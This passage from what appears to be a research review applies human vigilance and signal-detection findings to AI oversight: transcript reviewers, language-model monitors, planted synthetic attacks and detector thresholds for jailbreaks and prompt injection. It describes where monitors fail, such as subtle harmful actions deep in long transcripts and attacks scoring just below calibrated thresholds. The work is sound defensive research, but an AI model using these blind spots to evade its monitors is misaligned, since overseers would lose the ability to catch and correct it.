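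Researchers can separate lapses from the other two causes by varying the strength of the signal and plotting how often people say "yes" at each strength. This gives an S-shaped psychometric curve. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, use this model:

P(yes) = (1 − φ) × Φ((R − κ)/τ) + φπ

R is the strength of the evidence, κ is the cut-off, and τ is the observer's internal noise. φ is the lapse rate, and π is the chance of guessing "yes" during a lapse. A stricter cut-off moves the curve to the right, and more internal noise makes it less steep. Lapses without "yes" guesses lower the curve's maximum, so people sometimes miss even the most obvious signals.

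McCarley and Yamani, in *Hierarchical Bayesian Psychometric Curves Reveal Mechanisms of The Vigilance Decrement*, fitted psychometric curves to data from a 20-minute task in which people judged the gap between two dots. The journal version, *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021), reports a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses as the task went on. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, reanalysed data from the ANTI-Vea test and found no loss of sensitivity. They suggest that sensitivity fell in the dots task because people had to remember the standard gap and their memory of it faded.

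A later preprint, *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, counts against that suggestion. Its task also involved judging a gap against a standard. It presented 40 trials a minute in visual noise to encourage a loss of sensitivity, but the results gave decisive evidence against one. A reanalysis also attributed the loss of sensitivity in an earlier study to a misspecified model.

| Study | People | Judgment | Criterion | Sensitivity | Lapses |
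|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarley and Yamani | 99 | Gap between two dots | Stricter | Fell | Rose |
| Román-Caballero and colleagues | 553 | Displaced arrow | Stricter | No change | Rose |
| *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* | 356 | Gap between two probes | Stricter | No change | Rose |
| Gyles and colleagues | 180 | Average of four numbers | No change | Rose slightly | Rose |

*Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered replication, also attributes most of the decrement to changes in the criterion and lapses. Sensitivity may still fall in some tasks, but this now looks like the smallest of the three causes.

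### A task meant to measure both

In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) propose a task that could measure sensitivity and criterion together. People watch a stream of images and respond only to the one in ten that lasts 1,120 milliseconds instead of 800. Detections begin to fall within three minutes, so researchers can produce the decrement several times in one session. The task also normally produces few false alarms, so they suggest changing the instructions, the rewards or the frequency of targets to make people more willing to respond.

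Two later conference posters used versions of this task. *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* (Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues, 2025) tested 56 people with targets on 10%, 15% or 20% of trials. Sensitivity fell over time and the criterion rose. *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026) instead had people classify every image as short or long. The criterion rose by about 0.07 per five-minute block, while the change in d′ was too small to distinguish from zero.

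When people must answer on every trial, a failure to respond no longer counts as "no target". Lapses recorded as "no target" may therefore explain part of the lower d′ in the first poster. But the images in the second poster lasted about twice as long, so the slower pace could also explain the difference. Both versions were fast by Parasuraman's standard of 2.5 seconds.

### People who review transcripts

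The experiment by Gyles and colleagues resembles transcript review more closely than the others. They told participants to imagine being cybersecurity officers watching a network. Four three-digit numbers appeared every 1.5 seconds. The numbers averaged 490 in normal activity and 510 in malicious activity, which made up 20% of trials. The standard deviation was 20 in both cases, so participants could reach a d′ of at most 1 by using one number and at most 2 by using the mean of all four.

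Over 12 minutes, hits and false alarms each fell by only about one percentage point. The estimated lapse rate rose from 5% to 7%, but people also became slightly more precise at averaging the numbers. The published estimates imply that d′ while people were attending was about 1.5 in the first four minutes and 1.6 in the last four. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about a long shift in which almost nothing is malicious.

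The rarity of real cases is probably the greater danger for transcript reviewers. At AI companies that monitor their own agents, people usually see only what a monitor has flagged, so the monitor's threshold determines how rare harm is in their queue. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 84% of harmful transcripts and 2.3% of harmless ones. Reviewers would see about 270 harmless transcripts for every harmful one. If a context shift then raised all the monitor's scores by one standard deviation, as in the worked example, they would see about 1,600.

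Judging by the human evidence, reviewers would then dismiss more of the real cases that reached them. A change that only moved the monitor's decision threshold could therefore make the whole system catch fewer attacks, even if the monitor itself flagged more of them.

To test this, a company could hide known harmful transcripts in reviewers' queues, keeping their number the same and varying the number of harmless ones. Reviewers would rate their suspicion on a scale, which would give an ROC curve for each condition. The criterion should rise when harmful transcripts are rarer, while the curve should stay the same. Comparing the first and last hours of a shift in the same way would test for a vigilance decrement. Detecting a fall in the hit rate from 90% to 80% with 80% power takes about 200 harmful transcripts in each condition.

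Reviewers also have advantages that radar observers lacked. The text stays on the screen, and they can search it, reread it and ask a colleague about it. But a reviewer who expects to find nothing may stop reading before the harmful step, and changing the threshold for reporting would not help with a step they haven't read.

### Predictions for model monitors

A language model starts each call with the same weights and no trace of its earlier calls unless someone puts them in the prompt. The thousandth transcript of the day should therefore get the same score it would have got if it had come first, apart from randomness in the output. Rescoring a fixed set of transcripts throughout the day would test this.

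Context length therefore differs from time on watch. A monitor that reads 800,000 tokens in one pass may perform badly, but its performance doesn't depend on how long it has been working, and waiting doesn't improve it. Still, three of the conditions that affect people have plausible counterparts within a single long context.

The first is memory load. If it matters for models, they should lose more sensitivity on actions that are harmful only because of an earlier fact, such as a payment to the wrong person, than on actions that are harmful in themselves. An experimenter could place both kinds of action, each with a matched harmless version, at several distances from the start of a transcript and compare the AUCs. The experimenter could also repeat the earlier fact next to the action. If that restores the AUC at the same total length, the difficulty is in retrieving the fact or connecting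 it to the action.

Such a test should also vary how much the harmful action resembles the work around it. Klein and Feltmate doubt that memory explains Parasuraman's result, because the signal in the successive task was also much more like the non-signals. People may instead have habituated to the repeated tone. A subtle attack on a codebase also looks more like ordinary coding than an openly malicious command does, so comparing obvious and subtle attacks cannot isolate the effect of memory.

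The rarity of harm could affect a monitor that treats a long run of harmless steps as evidence that harm is uncommon. An ideal observer who initially considers every rate of harm equally likely, and then sees n harmless steps, should assign a probability of 1/(n + 2) to harm at the next step. The log-odds of harm are then −ln(n + 1), which is −4.6 after 100 steps and −6.9 after 1,000. If monitors behave at all like this, the scores of harmful and harmless actions should fall together, quickly at first and then more slowly, and the AUC should hardly change.

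To separate this from the effect of length, an experimenter would keep the number of earlier steps constant and vary how many are harmful. The earlier steps should come from other agents, because harmful steps by the same agent would be real evidence against it. The losses of sensitivity in *LongGuard* suggest that monitors don't miss harm in long texts only because they have learned to expect it to be rare. A developer could also try stating a higher base rate of harm in the prompt, though it's hard to predict how much a model will respond.

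A lapse in a model would be a verdict that does not depend on the harmful passage. Refusals and unreadable answers are visible examples. To find hidden ones, an experimenter could vary an action from slightly suspicious to blatant and plot a psychometric curve for each transcript length. More lapses would lower the ceiling of the curve, because the monitor would miss some blatant attacks at any threshold. Martin and Roger found that no model caught all the openly malicious commands in long transcripts. Lapses would produce this result, but a low overall score could too.

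Repeated runs would show whether the lapses are random. If a monitor randomly misses an attack 20% of the time, the chance that it misses the attack in all five of five independent runs is about 0.03%. If it misses attacks in the same transcripts every time, running it again will not help catch them.

### Rest breaks and fresh contexts

Starting a new context is more like replacing the monitor than resting it. Mackworth's participants still remembered the task and what they had seen after their half-hour break, whereas a model in a new context loses everything from the old one that the developer does not pass on. This removes distracting text and earlier verdicts, but it may also remove the user's instructions.

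An experiment could compare three monitors judging the same final stretch of a transcript. The first would read the full transcript, the second only the final stretch, and the third the final stretch plus a short record of the earlier facts. If the third discriminates better than the first, the extra text made discrimination worse. If it also does better than the second, the monitor needed information from the earlier steps. Cutting transcripts into chunks gives each call a fresh context, but when evidence is spread across chunks, each call has the same problem as the second monitor because it can't see the earlier steps.

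The reminders that Martin and Roger inserted after tool calls resemble Mackworth's telephone message. These reminders helped with obvious attacks but not with subtle ones deep in a transcript. The message and the reminders may work for different reasons. The telephone call may have made a bored person more alert, while a reminder puts the monitor's instructions closer to the action it has to judge.

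Biology seems to matter a good deal in the human decrement. Klein and Feltmate describe studies in which caffeine reduced a similar decline in jumping spiders, and in which dolphins kept detecting sounds for 120 hours, probably because they can sleep with half the brain at a time. Nothing in a model corresponds to sleepiness or boredom. Conversely, some monitors tend to miss passages in the middle of a text, which has no clear equivalent in the human results, where detections fall and then level off.

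A second human reader can catch what the first missed, because two people may lose concentration at different moments, although Gawron warns that vigilance can decline in pairs too. But two copies of a model that read the same transcript are likely to miss most of the same things.

### Planted tests

At many airports, software inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags, then notifies the screener that the item was a test. This measures the hit rate on the job, which is otherwise hard because real weapons are rare and nobody counts the ones that get through. It also makes targets more common and gives screeners feedback, both of which should keep their criterion from rising.

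AI companies do something similar. OpenAI and Anthropic use synthetic attacks to test the monitors that review their internal agents. These attacks are transcripts written to contain the kind of harmful action that a misaligned AI might take. If a monitor judges each transcript in a fresh context, the tests can measure how well it detects attacks but can't keep it alert, because its context doesn't include earlier tests.

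Testing human reviewers with planted attacks changes the catch rate being measured. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 3, treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, and adjusts perfectly to how common harm is. With one harmful transcript for every 270 harmless ones, this reviewer would catch about 36% of the harmful ones. If planted attacks raised the harmful share to 5%, the reviewer would catch 70%, and the same would be true of real attacks if they looked like the planted ones. The measured rate would be accurate while the tests continued, but far too high once they stopped. Real people adjust less perfectly, but a company that wants to keep the higher catch rate probably has to keep planting attacks.

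False signals also have drawbacks. Gawron compares them to crying wolf and cites evidence that irrelevant signals make people much slower to detect real ones. Reviewers may also learn to recognise tests by their style. Synthetic transcripts can similarly mislead developers about model monitors if the attacks are more blatant than real ones or look out of place in the surrounding work.

Planted attacks measure only the hit rate. Ordinary traffic can provide the false-alarm rate if harm is rare enough that almost every flag is a false alarm. Small tests also leave much uncertainty, since a monitor that catches all 50 planted attacks could still have a true miss rate of almost 6%.

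The two companies have published figures for only part of the process. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks get past later filters to a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases. The overall detection rate is the product of three rates: the share of attacks that the monitor flags, the share of flagged attacks that reach a reviewer, and the share of reviewed attacks that the reviewer escalates. If these were 95%, 80% and 80%, the system would catch only 61% of attacks. The research on human vigilance bears most directly on the reviewer's escalation rate, for which neither company has published a figure.

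## Fixed thresholds on unfamiliar traffic

Developers usually set a monitor's threshold before deployment, using traffic that may not resemble the traffic the monitor later receives. That threshold affects how many harmless cases are sent to reviewers. Four studies from 2026 tested monitors or safety classifiers on material unlike the material used to set them up, and a new threshold alone would not have been enough in any of them. One mainly shows a loss of discrimination, while the other three show both poor discrimination and a misplaced threshold. A fifth study, of updates to the monitored model, comes closest to showing a failure of the threshold alone.

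### Setting the threshold

The usual method needs only benign examples. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, define the threshold τ like this:

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the benign calibration scores

The threshold τ is set to give an intended false-alarm rate α. With 200 benign prompts and α = 5%, τ is roughly the tenth-highest score, and the monitor flags any prompt that scores above it. About 5% of later benign prompts will be flagged if they come from the same population. The method uses no harmful examples, so it doesn't guarantee what share of harmful prompts the monitor will catch.

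When benign traffic changes, the share of it that scores above τ changes too. Suppose benign scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at calibration, and scores on the new benign traffic have a mean of 0.8 and the same standard deviation.

| Intended false-alarm rate | τ | Actual rate on the new traffic | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 20% | 4 times |
| 1% | 2.33 | 6.3% | 6 times |
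| 0.1% | 3.09 | 1.1% | 11 times |

The proportional increase is larger at stricter thresholds. The AUC barely changes. If harmful scores have a mean of 4 and the same spread, it falls from 0.998 to 0.988.

Small calibration samples add further error. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that a threshold set on 200 prompts could produce up to about 9% false alarms by chance, even on traffic that matches the calibration data. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses the same minimum-sample formula as E-valuator. Under that formula, limiting false alarms to 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent benign tasks. One of Gao's tests had 23, too few even for a 10% limit.

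### Curated prompts and real users

Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that use a language model's internal signals to spot jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. They ran these and a simpler detector, which flags improbable text, on four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. They set the thresholds to give 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied the same thresholds to benign prompts from real users.

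The detector MTK, which compares a prompt's internal states with those of benign and malicious examples, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of benign prompts from ToxicChat, depending on the model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5% of prompts. Removing the WildChat prompts that contained obvious jailbreak markers made little difference. Calibrating MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat lowered its false-alarm rate, so the small size of the calibration sample does not explain the false alarms.

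Dolly prompts are probably too easy for this purpose. MTK and the linear probe also used them as benign reference examples, so their thresholds came from the kind of text they had already learned to treat as harmless. But traffic from real users also varies. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds carried over more reliably between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though still not exactly.

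Setting the threshold on ToxicChat brought the false alarm rate back to about 5%, but the hit rate fell sharply. The table shows results for MTK on Llama-2. Hit rates are averaged over twelve attack families, and d′ and c are calculated from the published rates.

| Threshold set on | Benign traffic | False alarms | Hits | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Dolly | about 5% | 96.5% | 3.5 | −0.1 |
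| Dolly | ToxicChat | 23.6% | 96.5% | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| ToxicChat | ToxicChat | 5.4% | 57.0% | 1.8 | 0.7 |

The attacks are the same in every row, so the drop in hits from 96.5% to 57% at nearly the same false-alarm rate comes entirely from the benign prompts. Real users' harmless prompts overlap with the attacks in score more than Dolly's do. Moving the threshold could fix the excess false alarms, but no threshold could make the detector perform as well on ToxicChat as it did on Dolly. The d′ values are rough because they assume that scores are normally distributed with equal spreads. The last two rows use the same scores, so their d′ values would match if that assumption held.

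The study doesn't compare AUCs against Dolly and ToxicChat, which would have shown the loss directly.

### High AUC, few detections

With the threshold reset, MTK still had a high AUC against attacks it almost never caught. The table's last column gives the hit rate each AUC would imply if attack and benign scores were normally distributed with equal variance.

| Family of attack | Model | AUC | False alarms | Hits | Hits implied by the AUC |
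|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | Llama-2 | 0.942 | 5.4% | 11.4% | 73% |
| Adversarial suffix | Llama-3 | 0.918 | 3.2% | 0.2% | 55% |
| Translation | Llama-2 | 0.902 | 5.4% | 3.4% | 59% |
| Evolved templates | Mistral | 0.925 | 4.8% | 10.8% | 64% |

The AUC is the average hit rate over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%. Developers who allow at most 5% false alarms use only the part of that range up to 5%, which can contribute at most 0.05 to the AUC. A monitor that caught nothing at false-alarm rates below 5% and everything at higher rates would have an AUC of 0.95.

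The suffix attacks on Llama-2 come close to this case. MTK caught 11.4% of them at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. The part of the curve beyond 7.6% therefore accounts for 0.924 of the 0.942 area under the curve, and developers who allow at most 5% false alarms would never use that part.

Such a sudden jump means that the attacks' scores lie in a narrow band, which is plausible because attacks built in the same way share many of the features the detector measures. The band sat above more than 90% of benign prompts, which gives a high AUC, but below the few highest-scoring ones, which determine the threshold. The detector can therefore catch or miss a whole family of attacks at once. On Llama-2, the suffix attacks scored so close to the threshold that a different calibration sample might have caught them all. On Llama-3, the miss depended less on the calibration sample.

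In 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, at least one family with 50 or more prompts had an AUC of at least 0.85 but a hit rate below 20% at the 5% budget. Excluding the suffix attacks reduced the count to nine combinations.

The detectors caught fewer attacks when the false-alarm budget was 1%. No internal detector caught more than 41.6% on average, though mean AUCs reached 0.962. MTK on Llama-3 had the highest AUC but caught 17.4% of attacks, with 0.6% false alarms. A linear probe on the same model had a lower AUC of 0.938 but caught 41.6% with 0.4% false alarms, so someone choosing by AUC would have picked the worse monitor for that budget.

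Other misses were failures to discriminate. HiddenDetect, another of the detectors, had an AUC of 0.09 against the suffix attacks on Llama-3, so it usually scored them below benign prompts.

The attackers in this study used published prompts and didn't adapt to the detectors, so a determined attacker might do better. But the study counts attack prompts rather than harm. When the researchers checked 40 replies that an automatic judge had classed as harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

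Monitors of agents show the same gap between AUC and detections. Gao trained a probe to predict whether an agent would carry out an instruction planted in the output of one of its tools. The AUC for single attempts was 0.922, but at the threshold for 5% false alarms the probe caught none of the 38 cases that included an unsafe attempt. Two other versions of the monitor had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% at thresholds meant to give 10%. Part of the gap arises because the AUC compares single attempts, while alarms are counted over ten attempts per case, which raises the threshold as it does for long trajectories. With only 38 cases, the true hit rate could be as high as 8%.

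Privacy researchers ran into this problem earlier. According to *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2022 that some attacks for identifying a model's training data looked strong on average but failed to identify anyone's data at realistic thresholds. Reporting hit rates at very low false-alarm rates has since become common in that field.

### Legitimate replies that repeat text

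Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested a monitor for planted instructions that spread from one agent to another. The monitor compares an email agent's reply with the records the agent retrieved and flags the reply if it repeats too much of the records' text. Legitimate replies can also do this, for example when a user asks for a quotation.

Xiao had two models, gpt-6-luna and gpt-6.1-sol, write legitimate replies. Each wrote 192 for setting the threshold and 192 for testing it, divided equally among acknowledgments, quotations, paraphrases and reused templates. The calibration rule allowed up to three alerts but produced none for either model, because the highest scores were tied and the threshold was set just above them. On the test replies, the same rule flagged 15 of Luna's 192 (7.8%) and 69 of Sol's 192 (35.9%).

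Zero alerts in 192 is compatible with a true alert rate of up to about 1.5%, so chance can't explain either figure. The test introduced new request templates and new record formats together, so it can't separate their effects.

A stricter threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the monitor was already catching few dangerous replies. Nineteen of Luna's replies were dangerous in that they made the next two agents follow the planted instruction. The monitor caught 11 of these at its default threshold and one (5.3%) at the calibrated threshold. It also flagged 7.8% of legitimate replies at that threshold, so a dangerous reply was no more likely to raise an alarm than a legitimate one. The AUC for dangerous replies against legitimate ones was 0.64, and 0.53 when Xiao pooled the results with those of an earlier experiment.

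Both the threshold and the discrimination were therefore poor, but it isn't clear that the new templates made discrimination worse, because Xiao reports no AUC for the calibration replies. The monitor may have discriminated just as poorly on those. None of Sol's replies spread the instruction, so the study has no hit rate for Sol.

The false-alarm rate also depends heavily on how often users ask for copying. At the default threshold, the monitor flagged all of Sol's quotations and reused templates, 4% of its paraphrases and none of its acknowledgments, for an overall rate of 51%. If quotations and templates made up 5% of traffic instead of half, with the rest split evenly between paraphrases and acknowledgments, the overall rate would be about 7%, with no change to the monitor or its threshold.

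### Datasets left out of training

A monitor can also do worse on unfamiliar traffic because it has learned the quirks of its training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to detect malicious prompts, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin instead held out each dataset in turn and trained on the rest, the AUC over all the held-out prompts was 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

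Many of the datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so a probe can do well by detecting which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the dataset with 89% accuracy from the model's activations, and with 96.6% accuracy from features extracted from those activations.

The best threshold for a held-out dataset, judged by F1, ranged from 0.01 to 0.73.

| Held-out dataset | Malicious share | Best threshold | F1 lost by using 0.5 |
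|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 95% | 0.01 | 17 points |
| deepset | 37% | 0.01 | 8 points |
| jayavibhav | 50% | 0.73 | less than 1 point |

Low accuracy at a fixed threshold can reflect lost discrimination or a poorly placed threshold. On jayavibhav, accuracy was 94.5% when the probe had trained on other prompts from that source and 69.1% when it hadn't, although the two tests used different samples. A new threshold would have improved accuracy very little, so the drop looks like lost discrimination. On deepset, a new threshold would have helped considerably.

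The BIPIA result is harder to interpret. The AUC was only 0.655, so discrimination was poor, but the very low threshold may reflect the dataset's mix of malicious and benign prompts more than the scores. If 95% of prompts are malicious, flagging every prompt gives an F1 of about 98%, and a low threshold flags nearly all of them.

Some of the fall in the overall AUC may also come from misaligned scores. Each held-out dataset had its own probe, and 11 of the 17 contained only one class, so most comparisons were between prompts scored by different probes. This can lower the AUC, just as pooling contexts does. Fomin doesn't report matching AUCs for each dataset before and after it was held out, which would separate this effect from a loss of discrimination.

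The false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold varied widely across the benign datasets. At a threshold of 0.5, held-out probes flagged 0.4% of Dolly and 17.4% of emails from the Enron corpus. Dolly had the lowest rate of the five purely benign datasets, which is further evidence that it is a poor calibration set for a monitor that will read other kinds of text.

### When the monitored model changes

A probe can also receive unfamiliar inputs even when the traffic stays the same, because a new version of the monitored model may represent the same prompt differently. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* with classifiers that detect toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text. They added random noise to the embeddings and left the classifiers unchanged.

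The AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and the classifier made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8. It calculates confidence from a score's distance from zero. Noise can push a score to the wrong side of zero, but it doesn't generally bring scores closer to zero, so a developer who watched only average confidence could miss the fall in AUC.

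An AUC of 0.50 means discrimination was lost, so a new threshold would not help. But the drift was artificial and much larger than the researchers suggest. They describe noise of 0.02 as turning the embedding by about 1°. By their formula, they added noise of that size to each of 896 or more coordinates of a vector of length 1. With 896 coordinates, the total noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, which turns the vector by about 31°.

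Sahoo and colleagues also report a collapse after moving every embedding in the same direction. This is hard to explain, because adding one fixed vector to every embedding adds the same amount to every score of a linear classifier and leaves the order of the scores unchanged. Rescaling the embeddings afterwards could change the order, but probably not by much. The study didn't test real updates, which they acknowledge may behave differently.

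In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes on open models of up to nine billion parameters and set thresholds for a 1% false-alarm rate. They then ran the same probes on each model's successor, with the same thresholds and prompts. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058.

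The table shows the largest rise and the one large fall, with d′ and c calculated from the error rates.

| Update | False alarms | Hits | AUC | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 1.0% → 15.1% | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 | 2.1 → 1.8 | 1.3 → 0.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 1% → about 0.06% | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 | 3.0 → 2.9 | 0.8 → 1.8 |

The change in criterion accounts for nearly all of the difference in the second row and most of it in the first. In the first row, resetting the threshold to a 1% false-alarm rate would give 35% hits after the update, compared with 40% before, so the monitor lost a little discrimination at the strict end of the curve.

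Eight of the ten large increases came from tests in which the newer model was usually an instruction-trained version of the old one, but read the prompts without its normal chat formatting. Updates between two instruction-trained versions may therefore cause less trouble. The second row is such an update, however, and its failure is more dangerous because a probe that stops catching half of what it used to catch produces fewer alarms for anyone to investigate, whereas a sudden flood of false alarms is hard to overlook. Both updates passed a check based on AUC.

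## When to recalibrate and when to retrain

Recalibrating takes less work than retraining, because developers can set a new threshold from a sample of benign traffic without changing the monitor. Retraining can restore lost discrimination, but it requires labelled examples of harm. It also changes every score, so developers then need to set a new threshold.

### What a new threshold can change

Changing the threshold does not change the ROC curve, and neither does applying a strictly increasing function to the scores, such as one that converts log-odds into probabilities. *proxymate* (2026) proves that such a function also preserves the AUC, because it keeps every pair of items in the same order. Rounding scores into a few levels is not strictly increasing, and the ties it creates can change the AUC. If the scores rank items poorly, *proxymate* recommends retraining, new features or a different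 model.

Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, altered artificial scores in two ways to test how much lost accuracy a new threshold could recover. Adding a constant to the scores left the AUC unchanged but lowered accuracy at the old threshold from 73.5% to 55%. Weakening the signal relative to the noise lowered the AUC by up to 0.13. A new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large constant shift, but only 17% to 37% of that lost to a weaker signal. Because the scores were artificial, the results don't show how often either change occurs in practice.

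### The best threshold for given costs

The right threshold depends on how common harm is and how costly each error is. Suppose a share π of items is harmful and correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging an item is worthwhile when the expected cost of missing it exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm. By Bayes' theorem, that happens when the item's likelihood ratio exceeds

β = [(1 − π)/π] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

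If benign scores have a mean of 0, harmful scores have a mean of d′ and both have a standard deviation of 1, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at score x is d′x − d′²/2. Setting this equal to ln β and solving for x gives the threshold that Landy derives, measured from the benign mean:

threshold = d′/2 + ln β/d′

This is Gawron's rule for human observers, measured from a different starting point. According to Landy, people given unequal costs or base rates typically move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. Developers, by contrast, can set a monitor's threshold directly.

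Suppose one item in 1,000 is harmful, a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and d′ is 3. If both errors were equally bad, the likelihood ratio β would be 999, but the greater weight on misses lowers it to 9.99. The threshold is then 1.5 + 2.30/3 = 2.27. The table shows this case and two context shifts, with losses in units of one false alarm.

| Situation | Threshold | False alarms | Hits | Cost per 1,000 items |
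|---|---|---|---|---|
| At calibration | 2.27 | 1.2% | 77% | 34.9 |
| All scores rise by 1, old threshold | 2.27 | 10.3% | 96% | 106.6 |
| All scores rise by 1, new threshold | 3.27 | 1.2% | 77% | 34.9 |
| d′ falls to 2, old threshold | 2.27 | 1.2% | 39% | 72.2 |
| d′ falls to 2, best new threshold | 2.15 | 1.6% | 44% | 71.7 |

With no monitor, the cost would be 100. So when all the scores rise and nobody resets the threshold, the monitor is worse than having none, but raising the threshold by 1 fully restores its original performance. When the mean score for harmful cases falls and d′ drops to 2, the cost roughly doubles, and the best new threshold lowers it by only half a unit.

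The threshold should also move when only the base rate changes. If harm became ten times rarer, the best threshold would be 3.03, at which the monitor would catch 49% of harmful items and wrongly flag 0.12% of harmless ones. Developers rarely know the base rate well, and if they used 3.03 when one item in 1,000 was harmful, the cost would be about 53 instead of 35.

The threshold formula fails when harmful and benign scores have different spreads. If harmful scores vary more, extremely low scores can also indicate harm, and in principle the best rule would flag both ends of the scale. With enough labelled scores, developers can avoid assuming bell curves by computing the loss from errors at every threshold in the sample and choosing the threshold with the lowest loss.

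### When the context is known

If the system records each item's context, developers can transform the scores differently in each context. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) points out that this can raise the pooled AUC, because it changes the order of items from different contexts. In the earlier pooling example, correcting for the offset would raise the AUC from 0.87 to 0.92.

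The gain can be much larger. Movahhedrad and colleagues construct a score that ranks items perfectly within each group but ranks the groups by an arbitrary label. If K groups are equally common and half of the items in each are positive, the pooled AUC is 1/2 + 1/(2K), or 0.55 for ten groups. Removing each group's offset would raise it to 1.

They also compared 35 uncertainty scores on 11,019 answers from a language model. In 66 comparisons, one score beat another on all four sets of questions but lost on some mixture of the four. Aligning each score's distribution across the sets removed all 66 reversals.

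Aligning scores across contexts can also remove useful information. In the version of the pooling example where the context with raised scores held most of the harmful items, the same correction would lower the AUC from 0.96 to 0.92. The ideal gap between contexts in that version is 1.39 standard deviations, close to the actual 1.5, so the raw scores happened to be nearly right. *On the choice of using raw or demographically-corrected scores* (2026) proves that raw scores have the higher AUC under certain conditions and corrected scores do under others.

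The cost rule sets each context's threshold using its own base rate, which determines how much of the gap to keep. With the same costs and d′ as before, a context where one item in 100 is harmful needs a threshold 1.50 above its own benign mean, which gives 6.7% false alarms. A context where one in 10,000 is harmful needs a threshold 3.03 above its benign mean, which gives 0.12%. Using the same false-alarm rate for both would flag too little in the first context or too much in the second.

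*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) sets separate thresholds for different parts of an agent's tool calls. Text from a web page may legitimately influence the body of an email, but it should never determine the recipient. Recipients, payment accounts and similar targets made up about 12% of the parts. A 1% limit on bad values across all parts could therefore allow about 8% among targets, if they all occurred there. In one benchmark, a single threshold kept bad values to 2.9% overall but let through every attacked target.

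With a separate threshold for targets and a limit of 1%, the violation rate for targets was at most 0.3% in all six models tested. The detector in that comparison used the attacker's own text, so a real detector would do worse. The protection also reduced the agents' utility to between 9% and 15%, while some single thresholds reached 43%.

Each extra threshold needs its own calibration data. This method needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration examples from a part to guarantee a limit of α for it, or 99 examples for a 1% limit. The credentials part had at most 22, so Rahman and colleagues pool rare parts under a shared threshold.

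### What data each step needs

Resetting the threshold on benign items from the new context is enough to restore the false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim tested this in nine cases, each a model update or a repeat on a second dataset. In each case, they rescored 1,000 stored benign prompts and reset the threshold, which brought the false-alarm rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target on average.

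They also tested a quick check for whether a reset is necessary, which estimates the new false-alarm rate from the mean and standard deviation of the stored benign scores. In 156 tests of probes at different layers, it flagged 92% of the changes that had at least doubled or halved the rate, and correctly cleared 90% of the rest. A check based on the AUC flagged only 2% of those large changes.

The benign sample has to match current traffic, since thresholds set on curated prompts failed on real users' prompts in tests by Tehabsim and colleagues. It also has to exclude harmful prompts, because they can raise the threshold. Shire and Kim tried an alternative that keeps the flagged share of live, unlabelled traffic constant across an update. When harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of that traffic, the threshold rose too, and the hit rate fell to between 21% and 32%.

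Measuring the hit rate requires labelled harmful prompts, because benign items can only be used to measure false alarms. After the most disruptive update in the study by Shire and Kim, resetting the threshold brought false alarms back to target on a second dataset too, but the hit rate there was 63%, compared with 71% before.

Detecting a small drop in a monitor's hit rate takes many harmful examples. With separate samples, 80% power and a 5% significance level, detecting a drop from 77% to 39% takes about 25 harmful items in each context, and detecting a drop to 67% takes about 315. If one item in 1,000 is harmful, finding 315 in random traffic would mean labelling about 315,000 items, so developers will usually have to write or plant harmful examples. Labelling only flagged items won't work, because they include none of the harmful items the monitor missed.

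### Thresholds that adjust themselves

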